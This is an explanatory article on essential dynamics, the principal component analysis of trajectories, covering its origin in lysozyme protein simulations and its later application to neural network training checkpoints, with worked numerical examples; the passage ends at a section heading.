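# Essential dynamics: from protein simulations to neural network training

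## Background: simulated proteins, training checkpoints and principal components

Essential dynamics is a method for studying the motion of a complicated system along the few directions in which its states vary most. An analyst finds these directions by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to a record of the system's states over time. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) named the method in *Essential Dynamics of Proteins* and used it to separate a few large collective motions of a simulated protein from many small fluctuations. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same procedure, under the same name, to neural networks, where the states are the outputs of a network saved at successive points in its training.

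Essential dynamics requires only a trajectory, which is a list of states in time order, each written as a long vector of numbers. It therefore applies to both a protein jostled by heat and a network under training, although the two have little in common physically.

### Simulated proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape, and its atoms are always moving. Laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography generally give an average structure, so researchers use molecular dynamics simulations to compute the motion. As *Molecular dynamics simulation for all* (Hollingsworth and Dror, 2018) explains, the program starts from the positions of all the atoms, calculates the force that the other atoms exert on each one, uses Newton's laws to update every position and velocity, and repeats. The forces come from a "force field", a set of formulas for effects such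 as electrical attraction and the stretching of chemical bonds. Chemists fit these formulas to quantum mechanical calculations and experimental results, but the formulas are still approximate.

Each step covers only a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because longer steps make the calculation unstable. The shape changes that let a protein function take nanoseconds, microseconds or longer, so a typical simulation runs for millions or billions of steps.

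Each atom has three coordinates, so the positions of a protein's N atoms at one instant can be written as a list of 3N numbers, or a single point in a space of 3N dimensions. The simulation traces a path through that space. Programs usually save only a fraction of the steps. One of the two simulations that Amadei and colleagues analysed followed 1,258 atoms of lysozyme, an enzyme from hen egg white, for one nanosecond in steps of 2 femtoseconds. It saved every 250th configuration, which gave about 2,000 points in a space of 3,774 dimensions.

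Before analyzing a simulation, researchers superpose every snapshot on a common reference structure, because a protein that drifts or tumbles as a rigid body changes all its coordinates without changing its shape. Superposing the snapshots removes six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation.

### Training runs and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training program feeds the network examples, measures the error of its outputs (the loss), shifts each weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one training step. The weights determine the network's output for each input, so each checkpoint defines a function, and a series of checkpoints records how that function changed during training.

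More frequent checkpoints give a more detailed record of training. Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and weights, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at step 0, ten at powers of two from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from there to step 143,000. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine more runs for each model size it covered, about 7,000 checkpoints in all. Other public collections are coarser. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists SmolLM3 with a checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, and Olmo 3 with none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first training stage. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared models from four families using roughly 20 checkpoints of each.

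Researchers who train their own small models can save checkpoints as often as they like. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for 150,000 steps and kept 2,203 checkpoints from each run. They ran every checkpoint on the same 512 input sequences, with 16 predictions per sequence, and joined each checkpoint's predictions into a vector of 8,192 numbers. Each training run thus becomes 2,203 points in a space of 8,192 dimensions, the same kind of object as the lysozyme trajectory.

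### Principal component analysis

Suppose a trajectory has T snapshots, x₁ to x_T, each with D coordinates. For a protein D is 3N, or less if the analyst keeps only some of the atoms; for a network it is the length of the output vector. The mean x̄ is the average of the snapshots, and subtracting it from each of them "centres" the data. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations: positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance matrix C collects all of these in a table of D rows and D columns:

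C = (1/T) Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ − x̄)ᵀ

Statisticians often divide by T − 1 instead of T. That rescales the whole table and affects neither the directions nor the proportions below.

PCA finds the direction along which the snapshots spread out most. For a direction v of length 1, the variance of the data along v is vᵀCv, and maximising this quantity leads to the equation

Cv = λv

A vector v that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, so C stretches or shrinks it without turning it. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, which is also the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, or PC1. PC2 has the most variance of any direction perpendicular to PC1, PC3 has the most of any direction perpendicular to both, and so on.

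Two more quantities follow. The PC score is the coordinate of a snapshot along one component, p_k(t) = v_k · (xₜ − x̄), and plotting it against time shows the motion along that component alone. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The space spanned by the first few components is the essential subspace. (Usage varies. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, reserve "principal component" for the list of scores, whereas work on trajectories usually gives the name to the eigenvector.)

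Jolliffe and Cadima also state that no other flat q-dimensional subspace through the mean lies closer to the data, in summed squared distance, than the one spanned by the first q components. The sign of a component is arbitrary because −v solves the same equation as v, so a score that rises in one program's output may fall in another's.

Shuffling the snapshots would not change the covariance matrix or the principal components. Hayward and de Groot (2008), in *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics*, point out that the input can even be a set of experimental structures with no order at all. Order matters only when someone plots the scores. The spacing of the snapshots does affect the components, because each snapshot counts equally in the averages. Protein simulations normally save snapshots at equal intervals, but in a Pythia run, 11 of the 154 checkpoints fall before step 1,000, so the first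 0.7% of training supplies 7% of the data.

### A worked example

A system with two coordinates might have these four snapshots, in time order: (1, 1), (1, 5), (3, 7) and (7, 7). Their mean is (3, 5), and subtracting it from each gives the centred snapshots (−2, −4), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2).

The first coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 6, and the second has variance (16 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6. Their covariance is (8 + 0 + 0 + 8)/4 = 4. The covariance matrix has 6 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two. Its eigenvalues solve (6 − λ)² − 16 = 0, which gives λ = 10 and λ = 2. The eigenvector for 10 is (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which both coordinates rise together. The eigenvector for 2 is (1, −1)/√2, the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

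| Time | Snapshot | Centred | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (1, 5) | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 3 | (3, 7) | (0, 2) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 4 | (7, 7) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 |

The average squared PC1 score is 10 and the average squared PC2 score is 2, matching the eigenvalues. PC1 explains 10/12 of the variance, or 83%, and PC2 explains the other 17%.

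Keeping only PC1 replaces the four snapshots with (0, 2), (2, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 8), which lie on a straight line. Each new point is a squared distance of 2 from the original snapshot, which equals the eigenvalue of the discarded component. The original path goes up first and then across, but this bend is lost because it is in PC2.

### The same components from a smaller matrix

The number of entries in the covariance matrix is the square of the number of coordinates, so 8,192 coordinates give 67 million entries. Some researchers run PCA on a network's weights instead of its outputs. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, the matrix would have more than 600 trillion entries. The time needed to find the eigenvectors grows even faster than the matrix. On the computer that Amadei and colleagues used, it took 24 seconds for 387 coordinates and 20.4 hours for 3,792.

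When there are fewer snapshots than coordinates, a shortcut exists. Stack the centred snapshots as the rows of a matrix X, with T rows and D columns. The covariance matrix is then C = XᵀX/T. Multiplying in the other order gives G = XXᵀ/T, which has only T rows and T columns and compares snapshots with snapshots instead of coordinates with coordinates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, make this switch at the start of their analysis. It works because of one line of algebra. If Gu = λu and λ is not zero, then multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

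C(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu)

so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue, and it needs only rescaling to length 1.

For the four snapshots above, G is

```
 5    1   −2   −4
 1    1    0   −2
−2    0    1    1
−4   −2    1    5
```

The eigenvalues of G are 10, 2, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 10 is proportional to (−3, −1, 1, 3), which is the column of PC1 scores up to a scale factor. Multiplying (−3, −1, 1, 3) by Xᵀ gives (20, 20), which points along (1, 1) as before. Using G saves no computation with only two coordinates and four snapshots. For a Pythia run, G has 154 × 154 entries, fewer than 24,000, however long the output vector is.

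The singular value decomposition of the centred data, X = ULVᵀ, gives both sets of eigenvectors at once. The columns of V are the principal components and the columns of U are their time courses, all scaled to length 1. L is a diagonal matrix of non-negative "singular values". Squaring a singular value and dividing by T gives the corresponding eigenvalue, and the product UL contains the PC scores. In the example, the singular values are √40 and √8, which give the eigenvalues 10 and 2. Carroll and colleagues present their analysis of transformers in this form.

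T snapshots give at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, however many coordinates there are. Centred snapshots sum to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and at most T − 1 of them can be linearly independent. For example, two points always lie on a line and three points in a plane, even in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

This limit affects how impressive a low-dimensional result is. A Pythia run can have at most 153 components with any variance. A study with 20 checkpoints per model can have at most 19, so if five components capture nearly all the variance, that is five out of 19, not out of thousands. A single run from Carroll and colleagues could have up to 2,202, but they analyzed the checkpoints of two dozen runs together. This gave them more snapshots than coordinates, so the limit was the number of coordinates, 8,192.

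### Variance and importance

PCA ranks directions only by variance. Jolliffe and Cadima note that using it to describe data requires no assumption about how the data arose, and they call the common practice of keeping enough components for 70% of the variance subjective. Essential dynamics does require an assumption, because the word "essential" implies that the discarded directions do not matter much. Hayward and de Groot write that, for proteins, the method assumes that the largest collective motions dominate the ones the protein needs for its function. They defend this assumption by pointing to the many cases in which researchers could link such motions to function.

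That defence is about proteins, and a large share of variance is no substitute for it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a long random walk in a space of very many dimensions puts about 60% of its variance in PC1, although no direction in such a walk has any significance. For neural network training, *Mode Dynamics* (2026) applied the singular value decomposition to the changes in a network's weights between checkpoints. Five leading directions reproduced almost all of the combined contribution of every direction, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.96 in every run. A few directions were enough whether the checkpoints were 1,000 or 100 steps apart, but the leading directions changed partly with the spacing.

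Principal component analysis uses the same arithmetic for a protein and for a network, and it always returns a first component. We therefore need a separate reason to treat the first few components as the part of the motion that matters.

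## The 1993 lysozyme study and the work it built on

By 1993, researchers had been describing protein motion with small sets of collective coordinates for about ten years. Amadei and colleagues applied an existing calculation to lysozyme, an enzyme that others had already studied. They assumed less about the motion than most of their predecessors and drew a stronger conclusion, that nearly all of a protein's directions of motion are irrelevant local fluctuations.

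### Normal modes

The first molecular dynamics simulation of a folded protein, in 1977, was of bovine pancreatic trypsin inhibitor (BPTI), a small protein that many later studies reused. It covered 8.8 picoseconds (0.0088 nanoseconds). Kitao (2022), in *Principal component analysis and related methods for investigating the dynamics of biological macromolecules*, notes that this is roughly one period of the slowest vibration of a small protein, so the simulation was too short to show any large motion.

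In 1983 three research groups avoided the problem with normal mode analysis, which does not require a trajectory. The analyst starts from one structure, adjusts the atoms until the potential energy reaches a minimum, and approximates the energy around that minimum by a parabola in every direction:

V = ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ

Here qᵢ is the displacement of coordinate i from the minimum, multiplied by the square root of the atom's mass, and the matrix F contains the curvatures of the energy. In these coordinates, Newton's equations reduce to the eigenvalue problem Fw = ω²w. Each eigenvector w is a normal mode, a pattern of displacement in which all the atoms oscillate at the same frequency ω, independently of the other modes. At temperature T the mean squared amplitude of a mode is k_BT/ω², where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A mode with a tenth of another mode's frequency has a hundred times its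 variance, so the slowest modes dominate the motion.

Levitt, Sander and Stern (1985), in *Protein Normal-mode Dynamics*, applied normal-mode analysis to four proteins, including hen egg white lysozyme. They described motion as rotations about single bonds, using 471 rotations for lysozyme's 129 amino acids. Across the four proteins, between 1% and 3% of the modes produced about 70% of the movement of the backbone (the chain without its side groups). In lysozyme, slow modes moved whole domains of the protein about the active site, where the enzyme carries out its reaction. Two of the 1993 study's main findings, that a few directions dominate the motion and that motion is large near the active site, therefore had a precedent in the same enzyme.

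The method's weakness is that it treats the energy surface as a parabola. Hayward and de Groot write that this approximation "breaks down spectacularly" at physiological temperatures, because a real protein crosses energy barriers and visits many minima. Levitt and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and described it as a trade-off, since normal mode analysis can solve its approximate equations of motion exactly, while molecular dynamics uses the exact equations but can only approximate their solution. The trade-off was attractive in 1985, when simulations longer than 100 picoseconds took too much computing time to be practical.

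### Quasi-harmonic analysis and the first covariance studies

If a protein did move on a perfect parabola, the covariance matrix of its mass-weighted coordinates would be

C = k_BT F⁻¹

The two matrices would have the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue of C would be λ = k_BT/ω². An analyst could therefore measure C in a simulation and calculate the modes and their frequencies from it. Quasi-harmonic analysis does this even when the energy surface is not a parabola. In effect, it replaces the real forces with springs that would produce the same variances and covariances.

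Karplus and Kushick introduced this approach in 1981 to estimate configurational entropy, the part of a molecule's entropy that comes from the range of shapes it takes. In *Quasi-harmonic method for studying very low frequency modes in proteins* (1984), Levy, Srinivasan and colleagues applied the approach to a simplified model of BPTI with one point per amino acid. They identified modes with periods of around 30 picoseconds and examined how the protein deformed along a few of them.

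Hayward (2023) explains in *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods for the Analysis of Protein Conformational Ensembles* that the calculation is principal component analysis (PCA) of mass-weighted coordinates. Its early users presented it as the inverse of normal mode analysis and focused on the frequencies. Hayward suspects that few people in the field noticed the connection to PCA at the time.

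In the early 1990s, researchers began to study the covariances themselves. Ichiye and Karplus (1991), in *Collective motions in proteins*, used them to find which parts of BPTI move together. They found correlated motion in many regions, especially those with regular structure, such as helices. Their matrix had one entry for each pair of atoms, the average inner product of the two displacements. This shows whether two atoms move in the same or opposite directions, but it misses other relationships. For example, if one atom moves along x exactly in step with another that moves along y, the inner product is always zero, even though each motion can be predicted exactly from the other. Amadei and colleagues used the larger 3N × 3N matrix, with an entry for every pair of coordinates, because it also captures twisting and perpendicular motion.

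Also in 1991, Kitao, Hirata and Gō compared simulations of melittin, a small protein in bee venom, in water and in vacuum. According to Hayward, this study and a later one on BPTI showed that water breaks the projected trajectory into small local clusters. A year later, García simulated crambin, a small plant protein, in water. In *A Comparison of Techniques for Calculating Protein Essential Dynamics* (1997), van Aalten, de Groot and colleagues credit García as the first to use PCA as a multidimensional least-squares fit in protein dynamics. García found that crambin's largest collective motions produced most of the atomic fluctuation and had several preferred positions, with rapid jumps between them. A single parabolic energy well cannot produce such motion because it has only one preferred position.

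### What Amadei and colleagues changed

Amadei and colleagues stated two differences from normal mode and quasi-harmonic analysis. The first is that they analysed positions without weighting them by mass. Mass weighting makes a squared displacement of a carbon atom count twelve times as much as the same displacement of a hydrogen atom. Calculating frequencies requires this weighting, but Amadei and colleagues wanted to find the directions in which the protein hardly moves, and unweighted distances are enough for that. Their eigenvalues are squared distances and have no associated frequencies.

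The choice makes little difference to much of their analysis, which used only the α-carbons, the backbone carbons that the side chains attach to, one in each amino acid. All α-carbons have the same mass, so mass weighting would multiply the covariance matrix by a constant and leave the components unchanged.

The second difference is that Amadei and colleagues did not treat the large motions as harmonic, or even as independent of one another, because doing so would have reduced the mechanics of a protein to "uninteresting vibrations". But in the same year, Hayward, Kitao and colleagues (1993), in *Effect of solvent on the collective motions in globular protein*, ran PCA on simulations of BPTI and assumed that the components behaved as effectively independent harmonic oscillators.

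Neither difference was entirely new. García had already reported strongly non-harmonic motion, and Hayward recalls that some of the PCA papers of the period also left out the masses. The 1993 paper stood out more for its treatment of the small motions. Amadei and colleagues called the directions of these motions near-constraints, meaning that the protein fluctuates along them as if held by stiff springs. They set out to show that a description of the protein could omit these directions.

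### The simulations and the procedure

Lysozyme breaks down bacterial cell walls. Its active site lies in a cleft that part of the wall has to fit into. Amadei and colleagues ran one simulation of the enzyme in vacuum and obtained another, in water, from A. E. Mark at ETH Zurich.

| | Vacuum | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Length analysed | 1 nanosecond | 0.9 nanoseconds |
| Temperature | 298 K | 300 K |
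| Water molecules | none | 5,345 |
| Charged groups | charges replaced by dipoles | full charges |
| Interval between snapshots | 0.5 picoseconds | 0.05 picoseconds |
| Number of snapshots | about 2,000 | about 18,000 |
| Coordinates in the covariance matrix | 387 (α-carbons) | 387 (α-carbons) and 3,792 (all atoms) |

The first step of the analysis removes the motion of the protein as a whole. A rotation of 10 degrees moves an atom 1.5 nanometres from the centre by about 0.26 nanometres, whereas Levitt and colleagues calculated an average internal fluctuation of only about 0.06 nanometres for α-carbons. If the tumbling remained in the data, it could therefore swamp the changes of shape. Amadei and colleagues shifted each snapshot so that its centre of mass coincided with that of the first snapshot. They then turned it by the rotation R that minimises

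Σᵢ |R yᵢ(t) − yᵢ(1)|²

where yᵢ(t) is the position of α-carbon i at time t, measured from the centre of mass.

Amadei and colleagues wrote that the precise way of removing the overall motion is not important, but later users found exceptions. A very flexible molecule, such as a short peptide, may fit the reference almost equally well in several orientations. Hayward and de Groot warn that the fit can then produce structural transitions that never happened, and they suggest fitting each snapshot to the previous one instead. The choice of reference structure also influences the covariance matrix, as GROMACS's *Covariance analysis* notes, so comparing two analyses requires the same reference in both. De Groot (1999), in *Native State Protein Dynamics*, mentions a proposal to analyse distances between atoms, which do not change when the molecule turns and so require no fit.

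Amadei and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of the fitted positions and then its principal components. The number of snapshots limits the number of components, so the 2,000 snapshots in vacuum would have been too few for an all-atom analysis, which has 3,792 coordinates. The 18,000 snapshots in water are well over that number, but they were taken only 0.05 picoseconds apart and are far from independent.

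They then plotted the PC scores against time and compared each distribution of scores with a Gaussian, or bell curve, with the same mean and variance. This tests whether the protein moves along each direction as if held by a spring. At a fixed temperature, the probability of a displacement s with energy V(s) is proportional to exp(−V(s)/k_BT). A spring of stiffness k has energy V = ½ks², so the distribution is a Gaussian with variance k_BT/k. A stiff spring therefore gives a narrow Gaussian, while motion between two energy minima can give two peaks. Amadei and colleagues also proved that if the directions with small fluctuations have narrow, independent Gaussian distributions, one can approximate the remaining motion by holding those directions fixed.

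### A few large directions

In water, the first 20 of the 387 α-carbon components (5.2%) contained 90% of the total fluctuation. With all atoms included, the first 35 of 3,792 components (0.9%) did, so the paper's summary figure of "less than 1%" applies only to the all-atom analysis. Including every atom multiplied the number of coordinates by almost ten but less than doubled the number of components needed, which suggests that most of the added atoms largely follow the backbone.

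In both analyses, Amadei and colleagues found non-Gaussian distributions only among the first 10 components. They judged this from plots, and the published ones show components 1 to 10, 20 and 50. The first 10 were also the only components whose scores had not settled into a steady fluctuation by the end of the simulation, which makes the shapes of their distributions harder to interpret. A protein that jumps between energy minima has a non-Gaussian distribution however long the simulation lasts. But a slow motion that the simulation covers only once or twice also gives an irregular distribution, even if the underlying energy is a parabola. The plots are therefore better evidence that the leading motions are slow than that they are non-harmonic. Later researchers raised wider doubts about such short simulations.

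Later work supported the non-harmonic interpretation with a numerical test. Hayward describes an "anharmonicity factor", the square root of the ratio of a component's variance in the simulation to the variance that normal modes predict along the same direction, which is 1 for harmonic motion. In a simulation of BPTI in vacuum, 12% of the components were anharmonic, and they contributed 98% of the total fluctuation. A simulation of lysozyme in water gave a comparable result. The large and small motions therefore differ in kind, but the boundary in BPTI lies well beyond the tenth component.

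Amadei and colleagues also plotted pairs of components against each other. Scores on components 1 and 2, and on 2 and 3, occupied a narrower region than independent motions would, while scores on components 1 and 50, and on 20 and 50, filled almost the whole expected range. PCA guarantees only that two sets of scores have zero covariance, which is weaker than independence. In the four-snapshot example in the background section, the PC1 and PC2 scores have zero covariance, yet PC2 is 1.41 whenever PC1 is ±4.24 and −1.41 whenever PC1 is ±1.41. The leading components in lysozyme likewise appeared to be coordinates of a shared, coupled motion, so it would be a mistake to read each as a separate mechanism.

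The components were nearly the same whether the analysis used all atoms or only the α-carbons. Amadei and colleagues checked this by taking the α-carbon entries from each all-atom eigenvector, rescaling them to length 1, and calculating their inner products with the eigenvectors of the α-carbon analysis. The first 8 matched, so the much faster α-carbon analysis was enough to find them.

They also inferred from the same comparison that the essential motion mainly involves the backbone, because the α-carbon part was about 20% of the length of each all-atom eigenvector, although α-carbons are only about 10% of the atoms. This inference depends on whether "length" means squared length or ordinary length. If all atoms moved equally, the α-carbons would supply about 10% of the squared length but about 32% of the ordinary length (the square root of 0.1). A figure of 20% therefore means that the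 α-carbons moved more than the average atom if it refers to squared length, but less if it refers to ordinary length.

### The link to function

In the water simulation, the first 5 components produced large motion at the active site. The two amino acids that carry out the reaction, numbers 35 and 52 in the chain, stayed rigid, but the entrance to the cleft was flexible, including five amino acids that help bind the substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on. Amadei and colleagues suggested that this movement "possibly affects" how substrates enter and products leave.

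In the vacuum simulation, most of the large motion was in the strand at one end of the chain, and the motion near the active site had disappeared. Amadei and colleagues concluded that simulations in pure vacuum appear unsuitable for studying biologically relevant motion. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of water, however, because the two simulations also used different force fields and each was run only once. It does show that the method can return a few large components that have no apparent connection with the enzyme's function. The calculation was the same in both cases, and the only reason to prefer the components from water came from knowing where lysozyme binds its substrate.

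The claims about function were also less settled than the name "essential dynamics" suggests. In the abstract, Amadei and colleagues wrote that the essential directions "seem" to describe functionally relevant motion. In the conclusion they cited "strong evidence" from inspecting the motions of lysozyme and two other enzymes, but left the detailed analysis to a later study. They did not compare the lysozyme components with structures of the enzyme in different functional states, or test whether blocking the motion stops the enzyme from working. They established a division between large and small fluctuations in about a nanosecond of simulated lysozyme, and presumed that it would extend to other globular (compactly folded) proteins.

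They also restricted the claim to a protein at equilibrium in one folded conformation. They wrote that a major change to another fold might alter the essential subspace, and that unfolding would increase its dimension. This restriction matters for neural networks because training is meant to move a network away from its initial state.

Evidence about function accumulated over the next few years. Van Aalten and colleagues list several cases. In thermolysin, another enzyme, the method revealed a hinge motion that opens and closes the active site. In a protein that carries retinol (vitamin A), three surface loops moved apart to make a hole through which the retinol could pass. In the SH3 domain, a small protein module that binds peptides, the largest correlated fluctuations were in two loops already known to take part in binding. The thermolysin case is the strongest of these because experimental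 crystal structures support it. The argument for the other two, as for lysozyme, is that the motion occurs in a plausible place.

### How the method spread

Hayward, who worked on one of the competing studies, writes that other papers of the time had similar findings, but that the 1993 paper's emphasis and vocabulary conveyed them better. The terms "essential subspace" and "near-constraint" helped people who ran simulations understand what to expect without having to think in terms of vibrations.

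The method was also practical, since α-carbons were enough to identify the main components. Analyses of more than about 1,500 particles exceeded the capacity of an ordinary workstation with 64 megabytes of memory, so van Aalten and colleagues later divided the atoms into groups spread evenly over the protein, analysed each group separately, and ran a second analysis on the leading scores from all the groups. By 1999, de Groot could cite applications to DNA and to collections of experimental structures as well as to simulated proteins.

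Amadei and colleagues had hoped to save most of the computation by simulating only the essential directions. Hayward and de Groot report that this proved difficult because the large and small motions affect each other in complicated ways. Researchers instead simulated every atom and used the leading components to push the protein towards shapes it had not yet taken.

The method is now a routine analysis tool. The GROMACS developers treat "covariance analysis", "principal component analysis" (PCA) and "essential dynamics" as names for the same procedure. Mass weighting, the first of the two differences that Amadei and colleagues claimed, is an option in the program. MDAnalysis' *Principal component analysis of a trajectory*, a tutorial for another software package, teaches PCA as a way to extract a protein's "essential dynamics". Roccatano (2025), in *Principal Component Analysis of Molecular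 Dynamic Trajectories*, describes PCA as a central and widely used tool in the study of dynamical systems. Researchers also still test new methods on hen egg white lysozyme. *Fast sampling of protein conformational dynamics* (2026) includes it among five proteins and derives collective motions from fluctuations in the atoms' velocities instead of the covariance of their positions.

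## How the method is applied to checkpoint outputs

To apply essential dynamics to a neural network, an analyst runs every checkpoint on the same inputs, joins the outputs of each checkpoint into one vector, and treats these vectors as the snapshots of a trajectory. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, took the name from molecular dynamics and defined the snapshot at training step t as

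a_t = (f_t(x₁), f_t(x₂), …, f_t(x_n))

Here f_t is the function the network computes with its weights at step t, and x₁ to x_n are the fixed inputs. If the network returns m numbers for each input, the output vector a_t has mn coordinates. A later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), does not include essential dynamics among the four steps of its method. Carroll and colleagues kept the procedure and extended it to many training runs at once.

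The snapshots can also be the weights themselves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed weights in 2018, and *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) did the same for small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. A point in the essential subspace of the weights is a network, so an analyst can test it. In the 2026 study, two to six components were enough to rebuild a final network with more than 95% of its original accuracy.

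Outputs can also be compared across runs, and even across networks of different sizes, as long as the inputs and the output format are the same. Weights are harder to compare because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes, so two runs can end with very different weights and the same behaviour.

### Choosing the inputs

An output coordinate corresponds to an atomic coordinate, and choosing the inputs corresponds to choosing which atoms to analyse. A protein has a fixed list of atoms, but a network has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs, so each output vector covers only a sample of them. The analysis cannot detect a change in behaviour that affects only inputs outside that sample.

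Hoogland and colleagues analysed a language model and a regression model, and Carroll and colleagues analysed 24 larger regression models together. In the regression problem, each sequence consists of pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, called a task. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

| | Language model | Regression model | 24 regression models |
|---|---|---|---|
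| Weights per network | 3.4 million | 51,717 | 2.65 million |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Checkpoints per run | 5,000 saved, mostly 500 used | 5,000 | 2,203 |
| Input sequences | 10,000 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Numbers kept per sequence | 1 | 80 | 16 |
| Coordinates | 10,000 | 81,920 | 8,192 |

The language model returns one number for each of the 5,000 tokens in its vocabulary at every position in a text. Keeping all of these numbers at 10,000 positions would give 50 million coordinates, so Hoogland and colleagues kept one number per position.

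The analysis of the regression model includes all 80 numbers that the model outputs for each sequence, although only eight are predictions of y. The other 72, nine-tenths of the coordinates, have no use and don't affect training, but they still change because they depend on the same weights as the predictions. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, kept only the predictions.

The researchers kept the predictions at all 16 positions. They consider this important because different regression algorithms give almost the same answer after many examples, so the early predictions are the ones that show which algorithm a network resembles. They also drew all 512 sequences from a single task that was in the training data of every run, so the inputs were familiar to all 24 networks.

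To test how many sequences they needed, Carroll and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 1, 4, 16 and 128 sequences. They call this number the batch size, but it is unrelated to the 1,024 sequences in each training step. With 16 sequences, or 256 coordinates, the PC scores over time looked somewhat like those from all 512, and they were fairly stable with more sequences. This resembles the result for lysozyme, where the 387 coordinates of the α-carbons were enough to find the leading components of all 3,792. However, the test only shows that more sequences from the same task add little. Sequences from other tasks could still give different components.

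An analyst can also replace the outputs with losses. Hoogland and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with the first use of trajectory PCA on transformers. In that version, each coordinate was the loss on one token, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Such a vector shows how wrong each prediction is but not in what way. For example, if the correct answer to a regression problem is 5, predictions of 3 and 7 have the same squared error, so a vector of losses would place these opposite mistakes at the same point.

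### Output changes that leave behaviour the same

Before analysing a protein, researchers superpose the snapshots so that drifting and tumbling do not count as changes of shape. The outputs of a language model can also change without any change in behaviour. The numbers it returns for the tokens in its vocabulary are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

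Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(c). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same even though the output vector has moved.

Suppose the four snapshots from the background section are the logits of a model with a two-token vocabulary.

| Time | Logits | Probability of first token | Logits minus their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 0) |
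| 2 | (1, 5) | 0.02 | (−2, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 7) | 0.02 | (−2, 2) |
| 4 | (7, 7) | 0.50 | (0, 0) |

PC1 of the raw logits pointed along (1, 1) and explained 83% of the variance. Movement in this direction changes both logits by the same amount, so it has no effect on the probabilities. All the change in behaviour is in PC2, which explained the other 17%. If the analyst first subtracts the mean of each pair of logits, as in the last column, the old PC2 becomes the only component with any variance.

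The correction is simpler than the one for proteins because it is a subtraction and needs no reference structure or fitting. But it has to be made separately at every position in the text, since each position has its own arbitrary constant. For a protein, the correction removes only six directions in total, three of translation and three of rotation.

Another option is to replace the logits with log-probabilities, which are also unaffected by a shift. The two corrections produce different components. Between times 1 and 2 in the example, subtracting the mean gives changes of −2 and +2, while the log-probabilities change by −3.3 and +0.7. An analyst therefore still has to choose a correction, and that choice affects the result much as the choice of reference structure affects a protein's covariance matrix.

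Hoogland and colleagues describe applying PCA to the logits of their language model but do not mention removing the shift. They would have to remove it before selecting one logit per position, because the mean depends on all 5,000 logits.

The size of the effect in a real run is hard to predict. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits at one position sum to zero, so the loss does not directly push them all up together. However, the logits share weights with each other and with other positions, and AdamW, the optimiser that Hoogland and colleagues used, rescales the step for each weight separately. Either can change the mean logit. The problem does not arise for per-token losses, which depend only on probabilities, or for the regression predictions of Carroll and colleagues, where any change in the output is a change in behaviour.

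### Centring, decomposing and projecting

Hoogland and colleagues write the snapshots as the columns of a matrix A and define the principal components as the leading eigenvectors of AAᵀ. AAᵀ is proportional to the covariance matrix only if the analyst has already subtracted the mean snapshot. In the regression analysis, the covariance matrix would have 6.7 billion entries, compared with 25 million for the smaller matrix described in the background section.

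When a protein fluctuates within one folded state, its mean structure is close to the shapes it keeps returning to. The mean over a training run, however, averages the outputs of untrained, half-trained and fully trained networks, so it may not resemble the outputs of any checkpoint.

PCA uses squared distances, which for a protein are squared displacements of atoms. Hoogland and colleagues point out that for a regression model, the squared distance between the output vector and the vector of correct answers is the squared-error loss on those inputs, up to a constant factor. Distance in output space is therefore directly connected to what the network is learning.

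Logits have no such connection, even after the shift is removed. With two tokens, increasing the difference between the logits from 0 to 2 raises the larger probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Increasing it from 8 to 10 raises that probability only from 0.9997 to 0.99995, yet PCA gives both changes equal weight.

The final step is to calculate the PC scores and plot them, either against training time or against each other. Hoogland and colleagues kept three components and studied the shape of the path for each pair of components. Protein researchers make the same kinds of plot, but usually to see which regions the protein visits and how often. In a training run, the path generally does not return to earlier regions, so the analysis concentrates on where it bends.

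### Several runs in one analysis

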